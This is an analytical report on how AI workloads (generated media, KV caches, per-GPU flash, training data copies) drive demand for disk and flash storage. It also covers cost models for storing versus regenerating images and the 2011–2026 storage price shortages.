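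*To Store or To Regenerate?* puts demand for AI-generated images at roughly 80 million a day by 2026 and assumes 3 megabytes per image, which comes to 240 terabytes a day, or 0.09 exabytes a year. That estimate may be low, because the paper also reports that ChatGPT users made over 700 million images in one week of 2025, or over 100 million a day on a single service. But even ten times the estimated 80 million images a day would need less than an exabyte a year, and operators could store less by regenerating some images on demand.

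Video files are bigger, but there is no comparable count of clips. If people generated a billion one-minute clips a day, about one for every eight people on Earth, each clip would take 37.5 megabytes at 5 megabits a second, and a year's clips would take about 14 exabytes. At 25 megabits a second, a year's clips would take 68 exabytes. Keeping three copies of each would raise that to about 205 exabytes, an eighth of the disk capacity shipped in 2025.

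The consultancy McKinsey expects even more data. Its *Generative AI spurs new demand for enterprise SSDs* projects that AI-generated content will need 141 exabytes of flash in 2030, 90% of it for entertainment media such as videos and images. If that 90% were all video at 5 megabits a second, it would hold over nine billion new one-minute clips a day, more than one for every person on Earth. McKinsey may have assumed sharper video or more copies of each clip, and it says this part of its forecast is hard to estimate.

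Raw recordings for training could also take up a lot of storage. A billion hours of video at 5 megabits a second takes 2.25 exabytes. Self-driving cars record much more per hour. At the 3 terabytes an hour that IDC once estimated, a thousand test cars driving eight hours a day for 250 days would record 6 exabytes. Keeping only the most useful 1% would reduce that to 0.06 exabytes.

The table compares these examples with disk output. The last column shows how long the world's disk makers would take to ship enough capacity for each one at their 2025 rate.

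| Data saved | Exabytes | Time to ship the disks |
|---|---|---|
| Training text, 100 trillion tokens | 0.0004 | 8 seconds |
| Text of a year's tokens, worldwide | 0.04 | 13 minutes |
| A year's generated images | 0.09 | 28 minutes |
| Every checkpoint from one 90-day training run | 0.12 | 39 minutes |
| A billion hours of training video | 2.25 | 12 hours |
| A year's recordings from a thousand test cars | 6 | 32 hours |
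| A billion one-minute clips a day for a year | 14 | 3 days |

### The KV cache

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the earlier ones. In each layer, the model computes a key and a value for every token. Later tokens use the key to judge how relevant that token is, and the value carries the information they take from it. The KV cache stores these keys and values so that the model need not compute them again. In the standard design, its size in bytes is

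2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens.

The factor of 2 counts the key and the value stored for each token. Heads are parallel sets of keys and values within a layer, and the head size is how many numbers each key or value contains. Meta's Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, and it stores each number in two bytes, according to *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026). Each token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, about 80,000 times as much as its text. A conversation of 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, takes 42 gigabytes, more than half the memory of an 80-gigabyte GPU.

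The size of the cache depends more on a model's design than on its number of parameters. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates that 128,000 tokens would take 105 gigabytes on Llama-2-13B but only 66 gigabytes on Llama-3.1-405B, a newer model with about 30 times as many parameters. Newer designs can have far smaller caches. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives a figure of 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs 890 bytes per token, because several layers share one cache and most of the numbers in it take four bits instead of sixteen. At that rate, 128,000 tokens would take 114 megabytes.

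Operators can delete a cache and reuse the space, so the storage they need depends on how long they keep each cache. The next table is based on the assumptions that the world uses 10 quadrillion tokens a year at a steady rate and that operators keep the cache for every token.

| Time kept | Llama-3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.4 EB | 0.08 EB | 0.001 EB |
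| One day | 9 EB | 1.9 EB | 0.02 EB |
| 30 days | 269 EB | 58 EB | 0.7 EB |
| One year | 3,277 EB | 700 EB | 8.9 EB |

Manufacturers shipped about 1,000 exabytes of flash in 2025, so the estimated need ranges from a negligible share of one year's output to more than three years' worth. The calculation probably overstates the need at today's usage, because an agent may read the same text many times and operators don't need to store a new cache each time. Rising token use would increase the need.

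*KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026) proposes that personal assistants store the cache from every past conversation so that they can consult it without processing the text again. For a user who exchanges 30,000 tokens a day, the paper estimates that a year of caches would take 0.34 to 3.6 terabytes on most of the model designs it considers, compared with 49 megabytes for the text. A billion such users would need 340 to 3,600 exabytes a year. At DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 890 bytes a token, they would need about 10 exabytes a year.

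Kfir and Kfir have not built the system, and there are two reasons to doubt that operators would keep caches for years. A cache works only with the model that produced it, so switching to a new model makes the old caches useless. Operators can also rebuild caches from the text, though this takes more computing. Permanent memory for a billion users therefore needs only about 0.05 exabytes of text a year, and any storage beyond that serves to make answers faster or cheaper.

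DeepSeek describes storage as one of the main bottlenecks to cheaper AI services. Its latest model keeps the part of the cache that covers nearby text off SSDs and recomputes an approximation of it when needed. Together with a smaller main cache, this cut the storage that each token needs on SSDs or in the server's memory to about an eighth of the previous model's. Cheaper caches may encourage developers to offer longer conversations and store them for longer, which would use up some of the saving.

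### Flash for each GPU

Another approach starts from the hardware. Greg Matson of the flash maker Solidigm gave an estimate in The Next Platform's *AI Eats The World, And Most Of Its Flash Storage*. He said NVIDIA recommends 15 terabytes of flash per GPU inside the racks, for checkpoints and other working data, and another 30 terabytes on the network for bulk data. A one-gigawatt site powers about 550,000 GPUs, so it would need

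550,000 × 45 TB = 24.75 million TB, or about 25 exabytes.

That is 2.5% of the flash that manufacturers shipped in 2025. At that year's average price of $70 a terabyte, it would cost $1.7 billion, which is little compared with the $50 billion that Huang gives for a data centre of this size. At Western Digital's early 2026 figure of $583 a terabyte for a large SSD, it would cost $14 billion, and the builder would have good reason to install less.

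The Next Platform then applied the figure of 45 terabytes per processor to all AI processors. It estimated that makers shipped 3 million in 2023, 7 million in 2024 and 10 million in 2025, which gives 135, 315 and 450 exabytes of flash. The 2025 figure is almost half of world flash output. That much could have been supplied, but the figure conflicts with estimates of how much flash data centres bought.

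*AI Impact On Storage*, a talk by Bolt, an engineer at the flash maker Kioxia, shows figures from the research firm TechInsights that put flash demand from all data centres at 286 exabytes in 2025: 157 for traditional uses, 43 for training AI and 86 for running it. The Next Platform's estimate of 450 exabytes is more than the total for all data centres and three and a half times the AI share. Its estimate for 2024 also looks too high compared with McKinsey's count of 181 exabytes of data centre SSDs that year, of which 13 went to AI.

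TechInsights' figures imply about 13 terabytes of storage for each AI processor shipped in 2025, less than a third of the recommendation. Estimates depend heavily on what each source counts.

| Estimate | Flash per GPU or AI processor | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey's AI total for 2024, divided by 7 million processors | 2 TB | demand |
| Manish KL, drives supplied with each server | 4 TB | one NVIDIA server model |
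| Dolphin Research | 7–17 TB | one NVIDIA rack |
| TechInsights' AI total for 2025, divided by 10 million processors | 13 TB | demand |
| Manish KL, whole cluster | 25–30 TB | a hypothetical 100,000-GPU training site |
| Solidigm | 45 TB | NVIDIA's recommendation |

Dolphin Research, an investment research firm, estimates that each 72-GPU rack of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation holds 500 to 1,200 terabytes of flash. The lowest figure in Manish KL's essay comes from a server with four GPUs and four 3.84-terabyte drives, or about 15 terabytes in total. The essay's summary multiplies those 15 terabytes by 100,000 GPUs instead of 25,000 servers, so its headline figure for that part of the cluster is four times too high.

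The 45 terabytes is a recommended configuration, and buyers may install less. A company with existing storage can connect new GPUs to it, and one that trains few models needs less room for checkpoints. The Next Platform's figure of 10 million processors also includes chips from other companies, whose customers have no reason to follow NVIDIA's design. Solidigm and Kioxia both sell flash and gain if people believe the need is large, which makes the lower figures in Bolt's talk for Kioxia more convincing.

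None of these estimates covers disks. NVIDIA's reference design has no disk tier, according to The Next Platform, although large cloud companies keep most of their bulk data on disk. The number of GPUs sold is therefore a poor guide to how many disks AI needs.

### Estimates for NVIDIA's context memory

In January 2026, NVIDIA announced a separate store for KV caches, now called CMX. It consists of SSDs that are close to the GPUs and managed by a processor called BlueField-4. Published estimates of the flash it will need in 2026 differ by a factor of almost 100.

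| | Flash per GPU rack | Racks a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | 9.2 TB | 50,000 | 0.46 EB |
| Citigroup, 2026 | 1,152 TB | 30,000 | 34.6 EB |
| Dolphin Research, 2026 | 1,152 TB | 39,000 | 44.9 EB |
| Citigroup, 2027 | 1,152 TB | 100,000 | 115.2 EB |

Tom's Hardware's *SanDisk to double price of 3D NAND for enterprise SSDs* assumes that each of the 18 servers in a GPU rack has one BlueField-4 with a 512-gigabyte drive. TweakTown's *Oh no* quotes an estimate from the bank Citigroup of 16 terabytes for each of the rack's 72 GPUs. Citigroup's figure is 125 times as much flash per rack, but it also assumes fewer racks in 2026, which offsets some of the difference.

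The estimates differ because they include different BlueField-4 processors. According to NVIDIA's June 2026 overview of CMX, the BlueField-4s in the GPU servers request data over the network, while others in separate storage servers control the flash. Tom's Hardware counted only the small drives in the GPU servers. In his notes on the design, storage specialist Glenn Lockwood describes the separate storage servers as little more than two BlueField-4s and 24 SSDs (Lockwood).

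The published figures for the storage servers roughly match the 16 terabytes per GPU that Huang promised. He said in his keynote that each BlueField-4 in the store connects to 150 terabytes. *Why AI Inference Is Quietly Rewriting the Memory Market?* (2026), by the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce, counts 64 of them in a storage rack, for a total of about 9,600 terabytes. TechRadar's *The battle of the SuperPods* reports that one of NVIDIA's standard clusters has 576 GPUs in eight racks. One storage rack shared among those GPUs provides nearly 17 terabytes for each.

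Citigroup's capacity per rack therefore matches NVIDIA's design, and the half-exabyte estimate leaves out nearly all of the flash. But Citigroup assumes that every buyer of the new Vera Rubin racks will buy the full amount of context memory. If only a third do, its 2027 figure falls to 38 exabytes. Some of the SSDs would also replace SSDs that buyers would otherwise have used for the same caches, so not all of them would add to demand.

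Citigroup's rack count for 2026 may also be too high. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's AI Rack Transition Accelerates* expects the older GB300 racks to lead NVIDIA's 2026 shipments and Vera Rubin to take the largest share only in 2027. Citigroup's estimates of context memory's share of world flash demand, 2.8% in 2026 and 9.3% in 2027, also look odd because they imply total demand of about 1,240 exabytes in both years. If total demand grows, the 2027 share will be smaller than 9.3%.

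It is also unclear what would fill so much flash. Of the 10 quadrillion tokens the world uses each year, 115 exabytes could hold the KV caches for about 13 days' worth if every model's cache were the size of Llama-3-70B's, or 13 years' worth at the size of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's. NVIDIA itself calls the KV cache "ephemeral", so a buyer whose models have small caches might need only a small part of the recommended amount, unless token use rises enormously.

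### Too little room or too little speed

A 30-terabyte hard disk has room for two 14-terabyte checkpoints, but at 250 megabytes a second it would take over 15 hours to write one. A developer who wanted to save a checkpoint in a minute would need about 930 disks working in parallel. Together they would hold 28 petabytes, 2,000 times what one checkpoint needs. Thirty-four SSDs, each writing at 7 gigabytes a second, could save it just as fast. At 2025 average prices, the disks would cost about $420,000 and the SSDs, at 3.84 terabytes each, about $9,000, even though flash costs more per terabyte.

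The difference is even greater when GPUs need many small pieces of data. Amir (2026), in *Kioxia says enterprise SSDs can serve as a viable alternative to HBM*, reports a demonstration in which Kioxia and NVIDIA connected 144 SSDs, holding 1.1 petabytes, to a rack of 72 GPUs. That is about 15 terabytes per GPU, close to Citigroup's estimate, but a demonstration of one rack doesn't show what customers buy. GeekRadar's *Kioxia put 1.1 petabytes of SSDs behind an NVIDIA rack* (2026) points out that the system's ability to read just 512 bytes at a time matters as much as its capacity. A GPU searching a large database often needs only one small entry from each location.

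Bolt considers a hypothetical SSD that makes 25 million such reads a second. It has to finish one every 40 nanoseconds, but each flash read takes about 45 microseconds, so the drive must run about 1,125 reads at once. A hard disk that takes eight milliseconds per read manages 125 a second. Matching the SSD would take 200,000 of these disks, which would add 6 exabytes of unneeded capacity.

Storage bought for speed can also use more flash than its capacity suggests. Bolt lists storing fewer bits per cell as one way to make SSDs last longer under heavy writing. When cells that normally hold three bits hold only one, an exabyte of storage uses as many cells as three exabytes of ordinary flash.

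In July 2026, Meta described how slow storage had held up its own AI work and said that storage bottlenecks remain one of the main causes of idle GPUs. During training, each GPU loads its next batch of data while working on the current one. If one batch arrives late, that GPU waits, and the others must wait for it when they synchronise. A delay that a person loading a photograph would hardly notice can therefore leave thousands of expensive GPUs idle.

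Much of the delay came from steps outside the drives. To find a file, Meta's old system looked up its location in several databases, sometimes in other regions, which could take hundreds of milliseconds. The data then passed through an extra server on its way to the GPU. Meta combined the databases, removed the extra server and placed storage next to the GPUs in each region. It also put popular data in the GPU servers' spare memory, which now serves about 80% of requests. If those requests are typical in size, the drives deliver about a fifth as much data as before.

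Meta says the new system can serve AI work without leaving GPUs idle. Better software and placement solved much of the problem, so the old system mainly lacked speed. Adding more half-empty disks to it would not have fixed the slow lookups. Meta did buy flash for speed, though, and noted that storage costs are negligible beside GPU costs. That suggests AI developers will pay for fast storage even when its price rises sharply.

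Storage space could still run short. Meta's engineers said in 2025 that their large clusters were often low on space, and the 2026 account doesn't say whether that has changed. It says Meta runs "hundreds of exabyte-scale storage clusters", but these also serve Facebook, Instagram and Meta's other products, and Meta doesn't say how much of the space AI uses.

### Copies and missing measurements

AI can increase storage demand without creating new information, because developers copy existing data to where the GPUs are. Meta's researchers used to copy a whole training set to a region before starting a job, which could take hours. Copying 400 terabytes of text to 20 regions would use only 0.008 exabytes, but copying a billion hours of video to the same regions would use 45 exabytes.

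Meta now keeps the master copy on disk and moves data through three faster layers as a job needs it: flash in each region, then flash and memory in the GPU servers. Meta deletes data from the regional flash after a set period. This takes less space than keeping a full copy in every region if each job reads only part of the data, or if jobs in different regions run at different times.

McKinsey expects copies of company data to become the largest use of flash for running AI. Many companies want a model to look up their own documents before it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. They copy the documents into a separate store, add a database of numerical summaries for searching, and often duplicate both in several regions. McKinsey estimates that this needed a negligible amount of flash in 2024 and projects that it will need 260 exabytes in 2030 if about a quarter of large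 companies adopt the method. The projection could be far too high if companies search their files where they are already stored.

The uses that could take up the most storage are therefore video, raw recordings, duplicated company files and KV caches that operators keep for weeks or longer. How much space all four take up depends on decisions about what to keep, and the public figures for them are projections or assumptions. Developers could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing how long they keep caches and recordings, how many copies they make, and how full their disks and SSDs are.

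## Cost models of keeping, deleting or regenerating data

When storage gets expensive, people can compress their files, delete some, or keep only what they need to regenerate them. *To Store or To Regenerate?*, a cost model by researchers at Harvard and the University of Virginia, compares the cost of storing AI-made images with that of regenerating them. On its 2025 figures, keeping a 3-megabyte image on disk for five years costs about 0.006 cents, and generating it again from its prompt costs about 0.1 cents. Keeping the image is therefore cheaper if there is more than about a 6% chance that anyone will ask for it in that time. If disks cost twice as much, the threshold rises to about 12%, so deletion would still save money only for images that are unlikely to be requested.

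### The model

The full model follows a growing collection of images from 2025 to 2045. Its main assumptions are:

- Disk costs $20 a terabyte in 2025 and gets 10% cheaper every year.
- A drive lasts five years.
- The operator adds one petabyte of images in 2025 and 20% more each year after that.
- Users request each image ten times a year on average.
- Computing on GPUs gets 30% cheaper every year.

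The disk capacity the operator has to buy in year *y* is

purchases(*y*) = new data(*y*) + purchases(*y* − 5).

The second term accounts for replacing drives at the end of their lives. If new data stayed at one petabyte a year, the operator would buy one petabyte of disk a year until 2029, two from 2030, three from 2035 and so on. By 2045 it would have bought 55 petabytes of disk to hold 21 petabytes of images. With 20% growth, it would have bought 356 petabytes to hold 225. The drives cost $1.52 million and electricity adds $0.08 million, for a total of $1.60 million.

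Regenerating every image from its prompt on request would cost about $68 million over the same period. Computing gets cheaper faster than disk does, so regeneration eventually becomes cheaper than storage, but only for collections started in about 2040 or later if the operator keeps them for 20 years, or about 2046 or later if it keeps them for five.

A third option is to store the latent, a small grid of numbers that a decoder turns into the image's pixels. The model produces the latent by refining random noise over dozens of steps. This refining takes nearly all the computing, so an operator who stores the latent only has to run the decoder when someone wants the image. For FLUX.1-dev, the image model in the paper, the latent takes a sixth of the space and decoding takes a two-hundredth of the computing. If the operator also caches finished copies of the most popular images, enough to serve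 90% of requests, the total cost falls to $0.44 million.

### With the disk prices of 2026

The right price for 2026 depends on the buyer. *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reported in September that disk and SSD prices had both doubled. *Hard Drive pricing has gotten bad* (Kretzschmar, 2026) found that the same 20 TB retail drive rose from $249.99 in November 2024 to $549.99, or $27.50 a terabyte, two years later. Large customers pay much less. In the quarter covered by *Seagate HAMRing customers* (Mellor, 2026), Seagate earned $3.6 billion on 218 exabytes, or about $16.50 a terabyte.

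The model's starting price of $20 is therefore still reasonable. Its assumption that disks get 10% cheaper every year looks less reasonable, since WD's average price per terabyte rose by 28% in a year, according to 鲍. The table shows the case with 20% growth at other disk prices, with computing and electricity costs unchanged.

| Disk price per terabyte | Store every image | Store latents, with a cache | Regenerate from prompts, with a cache |
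|---|---|---|---|
| $20, falling 10% a year | $1.6 million | $0.44 million | $6.9 million |
| $40, falling 10% a year | $3.1 million | $0.82 million | $7.0 million |
| $20, flat | $7.2 million | $1.8 million | $7.3 million |
| $40, flat | $14.3 million | $3.6 million | $7.9 million |

Latents cost about a quarter as much as full images in every row, so that result holds up, but the result for prompts doesn't. If disks stayed at $20 for 20 years, regenerating images with a cache would cost about the same as storing everything, and if they stayed at $40, regenerating would be much cheaper. Even without a cache, regenerating would be cheaper than storing everything for 20-year collections started in about 2031 if disks stayed at $20, or 2029 if they stayed at $40, instead of 2040.

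These earlier dates are not very plausible, though, because they depend on disk prices not falling for two decades while GPU computing keeps getting 30% cheaper every year. AI demand strong enough to keep disks expensive might keep GPUs expensive too. The model also assumes a low price for computing. *LatentStore* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study by much of the same team, gives a rental price of $2.50 an hour for an H100, a data centre GPU that takes about four seconds to generate an image. That comes to 0.28 cents an image, nearly three times the model's figure. For now, an operator that deleted its images and kept only the prompts would lose money on almost any image that somebody later requested.

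### Latents against ordinary compression

The researchers also tested the model on records from Civitai, a site where people share AI-generated images. Over almost three years, users made 2.07 billion requests for 92.3 million images. At 2025 prices, storing the full images on disk would have cost about $5,800, compared with $2,900 for storing latents with a cache and a total of $2.11 million for regenerating the images from their prompts. If disks cost twice as much, storing full images would cost about $11,300 and storing latents $4,400, so latents would save about 60% instead of 50%.

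However, the cost model leaves out compression, and 3 megabytes is the size of an uncompressed image. Wang and colleagues report that images from the same image generator average 1.3 megabytes as PNG files, a format that compresses without losing detail. Latents compress too, to about 0.32 megabytes. At these sizes, full images on Civitai would cost about $2,500 and latents $2,200, a saving of only 12%. Doubling the disk price would raise the saving to nearly 40%.

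Wang and colleagues built a working system that stores images as compressed latents, which took 78.7% less space than PNG files across 500,000 images from two models. The cost saving was smaller because the operator also has to pay for decoding and a cache. For the Civitai records, at cloud storage prices, the saving was 56% with a cheap consumer GPU but only 5% with an H100, assuming the operator pays for GPUs only while they are decoding. Keeping enough H100s running to handle the busiest minute would eliminate the saving, even over a projection to 2050.

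Compressing images as JPEG or WebP is much simpler than storing latents and saves about as much space. At high quality settings, these formats, which discard detail that people hardly notice, produced files of 333 and 260 kilobytes, compared with about 290 for latents. Storing all of Civitai's images as JPEGs of that size would cost about $650, less than a third as much as storing latents, and would need no GPU. Latents are more faithful, with about a tenth of the average squared error of JPEG or WebP files of similar size, even when a different type of GPU decoded them. This matters for editing the image or training a model on it, but probably not for viewing it.

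The cost of the cache can also cancel the saving from regenerating images. *To Store or To Regenerate?* puts its cache on disk, but a busy site may need SSDs, which now cost far more (Tom's Hardware, *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs*). At that ratio, the paper's cache for Civitai would cost about $10,300, more than storing every full image on disk. A site that stored full images would probably want some fast storage too, but its cache could be much smaller, because a request that missed it would need a disk read and no GPU.

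### Disk against tape

*To Store or To Regenerate?* compares the cost of keeping full images on disk and on tape. These are its totals for 2025 to 2045 with 20% growth.

| | Disk | Tape |
|---|---|---|
| Disks or cartridges | $1,515,000 | $504,000 |
| Tape drives | none | $160,000 |
| Library | none | $750,000 |
| Electricity | $81,000 | $8,000 |
| Total | $1,597,000 | $1,422,000 |

Cartridges cost a third as much as disks, partly because makers rate them for 15 to 30 years, so the operator buys each one only once. A cartridge on a shelf also uses no power. But tape needs drives and a library, the cabinet and robot that hold and fetch the cartridges. The library costs about $100 per slot, and by 2045 the collection fills 7,500 slots. The library therefore costs more than the cartridges, which leaves tape only 11% cheaper than disk overall.

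This probably understates tape's advantage. In the model, the price of tape per terabyte falls by 10% a year but every cartridge still holds 30 terabytes, so the library cost per terabyte never falls. By 2042, a library slot without a cartridge costs as much per terabyte as a new disk. In practice, tape has become cheaper per terabyte because cartridges hold more. In the paper's data, the price of a cartridge rose from $117 in 2013 to $312 in 2025, while its capacity grew twelvefold. If the whole fall in price per terabyte came from growing capacity, the library would cost about $170,000 and tape would cost roughly half as much as disk.

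Flat prices would also favor tape, because its owner doesn't have to buy replacements at the higher price. If disk stayed at $20 a terabyte and tape at $10, disk would cost 2.3 times as much as tape over the period, even counting the model's expensive tape library.

For small archives, tape costs more than disk. Storing Civitai's 0.28 petabytes on tape would cost $23,800, four times as much as on disk, because the model includes two tape drives at $10,000 each. At the model's 2025 prices, tape becomes cheaper over five years for archives above a threshold between 2.5 and 3 petabytes. Tape is also too slow for images that people browse.

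### Duplicates and deletion

Deduplication software splits files into blocks, computes a short fingerprint of each block, and stores blocks with the same fingerprint only once. It works best on backups. If a company keeps 30 daily copies of a 10-terabyte system and 1% of the data changes each day, the copies would take 300 terabytes in full but about 13 after deduplication. Generated images would probably benefit much less, since two images from the same prompt usually differ in almost every pixel, though neither of the two image studies measures the savings. Deduplication can't remove copies that a company keeps on purpose, such as training data stored near GPUs in several regions.

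Deletion saves more when a collection is growing slowly. If the operator in the model deleted every image after five years, it would never need to move old images to new drives. With a constant petabyte of new images a year, that would cut spending on disks by 48%, or by 62% if disk prices stayed flat. With 20% growth, the savings would be 33% and 37%, because most of the images would be recent.

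People soon lose interest in most images. Wang and colleagues found that 69% of Civitai's images had fewer than ten views, and that daily views of even the most popular 1% fell more than a hundredfold within a year. But 6% of repeat views came more than 30 days after the previous one, so deleting images after a short period without views would remove some that people still wanted. Moving old images to cheaper storage would keep them available. In the same study's projection to 2050, moving full images to a slower class of cloud storage after five years roughly halved the cost. At constant prices, this was cheaper than storing latents and decoding them on an H100.

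Some buyers are already reconsidering how much hardware they need. Kretzschmar, who usually replaces one or two of about ten home drives each year, is thinking of moving everything onto five larger ones. Kovar (2026), in *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent*, reports that the storage company raised prices for disk-based products by up to 40% and urged its resellers to help customers rethink how much capacity they need. Neither example shows how much less data people are keeping.

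### The case for keeping more

Deleting data safely requires some idea of what will be useful later. In *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI*, Yamanaka, Miyashita and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents usually can't know this. Most agents with long-term memory save only the facts that seem relevant to their current task and discard the rest. The paper instead proposes "Store Then On-demand Extract", in which the agent keeps its raw experience and picks out what it needs for each new task.

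In one test, two agents answered questions about a company's internal rules, and each could fetch documents from the company's database at most 100 times. One agent kept only the passage that answered the current question, so it often had to fetch the same document again and reached the limit sooner. The other kept whole documents and answered more questions correctly.

The experiment favours keeping everything, because it limits how often an agent can fetch documents but puts no price on storing them. An agent that could fetch a document again for almost nothing would have less reason to keep a copy. The argument for keeping data is stronger when the data records something nobody can repeat, such as a robot's failed attempt at a task or a conversation with a customer.

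Yamanaka and colleagues, who work for the flash vendor Kioxia, acknowledge that their approach needs substantially more storage. How much more depends on the form in which an agent keeps its experience. At four bytes a token, an agent that handles a million tokens a day produces about 1.5 gigabytes of text a year, which would cost 3 cents to store on disk. Yamanaka and colleagues argue that the KV cache is the best form. On Llama-3-70B, a year of caches would take about 120 terabytes and cost $8,400 at the average 2025 flash price. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's caches are much smaller and would cost about $23. Since an agent can rebuild its caches from the text, the value of raw experience is a good reason to store more text, but it does little to justify buying a lot of flash.

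Laws and audits can also require people to keep data regardless of cost. American securities rules require brokers to keep many business records for three to six years, and the EU's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping the logs of high-risk AI systems. But the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary.

For text, such duties would hardly affect demand for disks. At today's usage, six years of text from every AI service would fill 0.24 exabytes and need about $5 million of disks. Adding screenshots, at the rate assumed in the previous section, would raise the totals to about 30 exabytes and $600 million.

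An operator with a duty to keep exact records may not be able to save space by deleting them and regenerating them later. When Wang and colleagues decoded the same latents on two types of GPU, only 47% of the colour values matched exactly. Most of the others differed by no more than 3 on a scale of 255. A viewer wouldn't notice such small differences, but the files would fail a check that they were identical. To reproduce the original exactly, the operator would have to preserve the decoder, its software and the same type of GPU for as long as the duty lasted.

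## Shortages observed in the market, from 2011 to 2026

Storage has run short before, for reasons unrelated to AI. In those episodes, either supply or demand changed suddenly while the other stayed roughly the same, which makes them a useful guide to how far prices move in a shortage and how long they take to settle.

### Floods, a cryptocurrency and a slump

In October 2011, floods in Thailand stopped many of the factories that made hard drives and their parts. Western Digital, which built most of its drives there, reported shipping 57.8 million drives in the quarter before the floods and 28.5 million in the next. World shipments fell by roughly 30%, and prices nearly doubled. Factories recovered within about a year, but prices took longer to come down. According to Lauhoff and Decad, a terabyte cost an average of $100 in both 2010 and 2012, then $61 in 2014.

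The 2021 shortage came from a surge in demand. Chia, a cryptocurrency launched that March, gives people a better chance of earning coins the more disk space they fill with otherwise useless data. The space its users had filled grew from under one exabyte in early April to about 30 in July. Although this was only about 3% of the disk capacity shipped that year, the demand arrived within a few months and was mainly for large drives sold in shops, which became scarce and expensive. The coin then lost more than half its value, and the surge in demand ended.

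By 2022, supply exceeded demand because many customers had stocked up during the pandemic and were now buying less. Deliveries of enterprise storage capacity grew by only 2.2% in 2022 and 4% in 2023, about 6% in total. They would have grown by 25% at 12% a year, the average growth rate of disk shipments since 2012. Makers cut production, and some of the lines they closed never reopened.

### Monroe's Law

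Monroe's Law, a rule of thumb named after the storage analyst John Monroe, states that demand for storage fades once makers can meet it. One reason is double ordering. A company that needs ten petabytes and expects delays may order ten from each of two makers, accept the first delivery, and cancel the other order. If half of all customers do this, makers receive orders for 50% more storage than customers need, and the excess disappears as soon as deliveries speed up.

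Stockpiling has a similar effect even if nobody cancels an order. Suppose a company uses one petabyte a week and normally holds four weeks' supply. In a shortage it decides to hold twelve weeks' supply, so it buys 60 petabytes that year instead of 52. The next year it no longer fears running short, so it goes back to holding four weeks' supply and buys only 44. Its purchases fall by 27%, although it still uses one petabyte a week.

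Monroe's Law is a good reason not to treat a full order book as a measure of how much storage people need. However, it doesn't predict when demand will fade, and sometimes most of the demand is real.

### Disks sell out

By September 2025, buyers were waiting more than 52 weeks for nearline drives, according to TrendForce figures in Tom's Hardware's *Expect HDD, SSD shortages as AI rewrites the rules of storage hierarchy* (2025). Western Digital told customers it was raising prices on all its disks because of "unprecedented demand".

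Cloud companies that couldn't wait a year for hard drives bought SSDs, which then cost four or five times as much per terabyte. A TrendForce analysis in I-Connect007's *NAND Flash Prices to Rise 5–10% in 4Q25* reports that the market had expected flash prices to stabilise in late 2025 until these orders arrived. SanDisk raised its prices by 10%, and Micron temporarily stopped quoting prices.

The disk market is so large that even a small shift in demand from disks to SSDs matters a lot to flash makers. If customers had moved 3% of 2025's disk purchases to SSDs, this would have required about 50 exabytes of extra flash, or 5% of the world's output. TrendForce's *AI Server Storage Demand Surges* (March 2026) still reported severe disk shortages and said they had worsened the flash shortage.

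Early in 2026, Western Digital and Seagate told investors that they had sold nearly all of that year's output, according to heise's *WD and Seagate confirm*. Western Digital had firm purchase orders from its seven largest customers through 2026. It also had what it called "robust commercial agreements" with three of its top five customers, two lasting through 2027 and one through 2028. The different wording may mean that the later commitments are less binding. Seagate had allocated all its nearline capacity for 2026 and was about to start taking orders for 2027.

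By July, Seagate had allocated most of its nearline output into 2028, according to ITPro's *AI helps Seagate sell out of exabyte hard drives*. On the earnings call where Seagate reported this, its chief executive said customers were paying more than the contract price for extra capacity (龙玥, 2026, *希捷电话会：全年每季毛利率都会涨*). By October, some cloud customers' agreements ran to 2030 (鲍, 2026, *希捷电话会：产能已锁至2028*).

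Prices rose more slowly for contract customers than for other buyers, because makers can usually raise contract prices only when a contract is renewed. Seagate's revenue per terabyte rose 17%, from about $16.50 in April to June 2026 to about $19 in the next quarter.

### Flash prices multiply

Large buyers of flash usually agree on contract prices for a month or a quarter at a time. TrendForce surveys these prices, and it repeatedly revised its forecasts as prices rose.

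| Quarter | TrendForce's figure for the rise in flash contract prices |
|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 5–10%, forecast in September |
| Q1 2026 | 33–38% in January, 55–60% in February, 85–90% in March |
| Q2 2026 | 70–75% |
| Q3 2026 | 10–15% |
| Q4 2026 | 15–20% in early October, 8–13% in November |

The forecast for late 2025 was soon out of date. In November alone, contract prices for some flash wafers rose by more than 60%, according to DRAMeXchange's *NAND Flash Wafer Supply Tightens Further* (2025).

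The three figures for the first quarter of 2026 come from *AI Infrastructure Is Absorbing NAND Supply* (2026), a summary by the parts distributor IBS Electronics. In August, Tom's Hardware still gave the February figure of 55–60%. Compounding the midpoint of each range gives a 3.4-fold rise in contract prices from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026 with the February figure, and a fourfold rise with the March one.

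Prices for finished drives fit the higher March figure better than the February one. Sozinov, in *SSD prices explode by 303 % in a year*, reports that the contract price of a 256-gigabyte SSD rose fourfold, from $33.30 in the third quarter of 2025 to $134.20 a year later. The survey figures imply a 3.9-fold rise over those four quarters using the March figure and a 3.3-fold rise using the February one.

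Prices of large SSDs for data centres rose even more. The August 2026 edition of an index from VDURA, which sells storage systems that combine SSDs and disks, listed a 30-terabyte SSD at $22,600, up from $3,460 a year earlier. A disk of the same size went from $495 to $1,216. This took flash from 7 to 18.6 times the price of disk, after a peak of 23.2 times in the first quarter. VDURA benefits if customers think all-flash systems are too expensive, and Tom's Hardware notes that it had already raised one of its earlier SSD prices from $10,950 to $17,500. But Western Digital's early 2026 prices give an even higher ratio of about 26.

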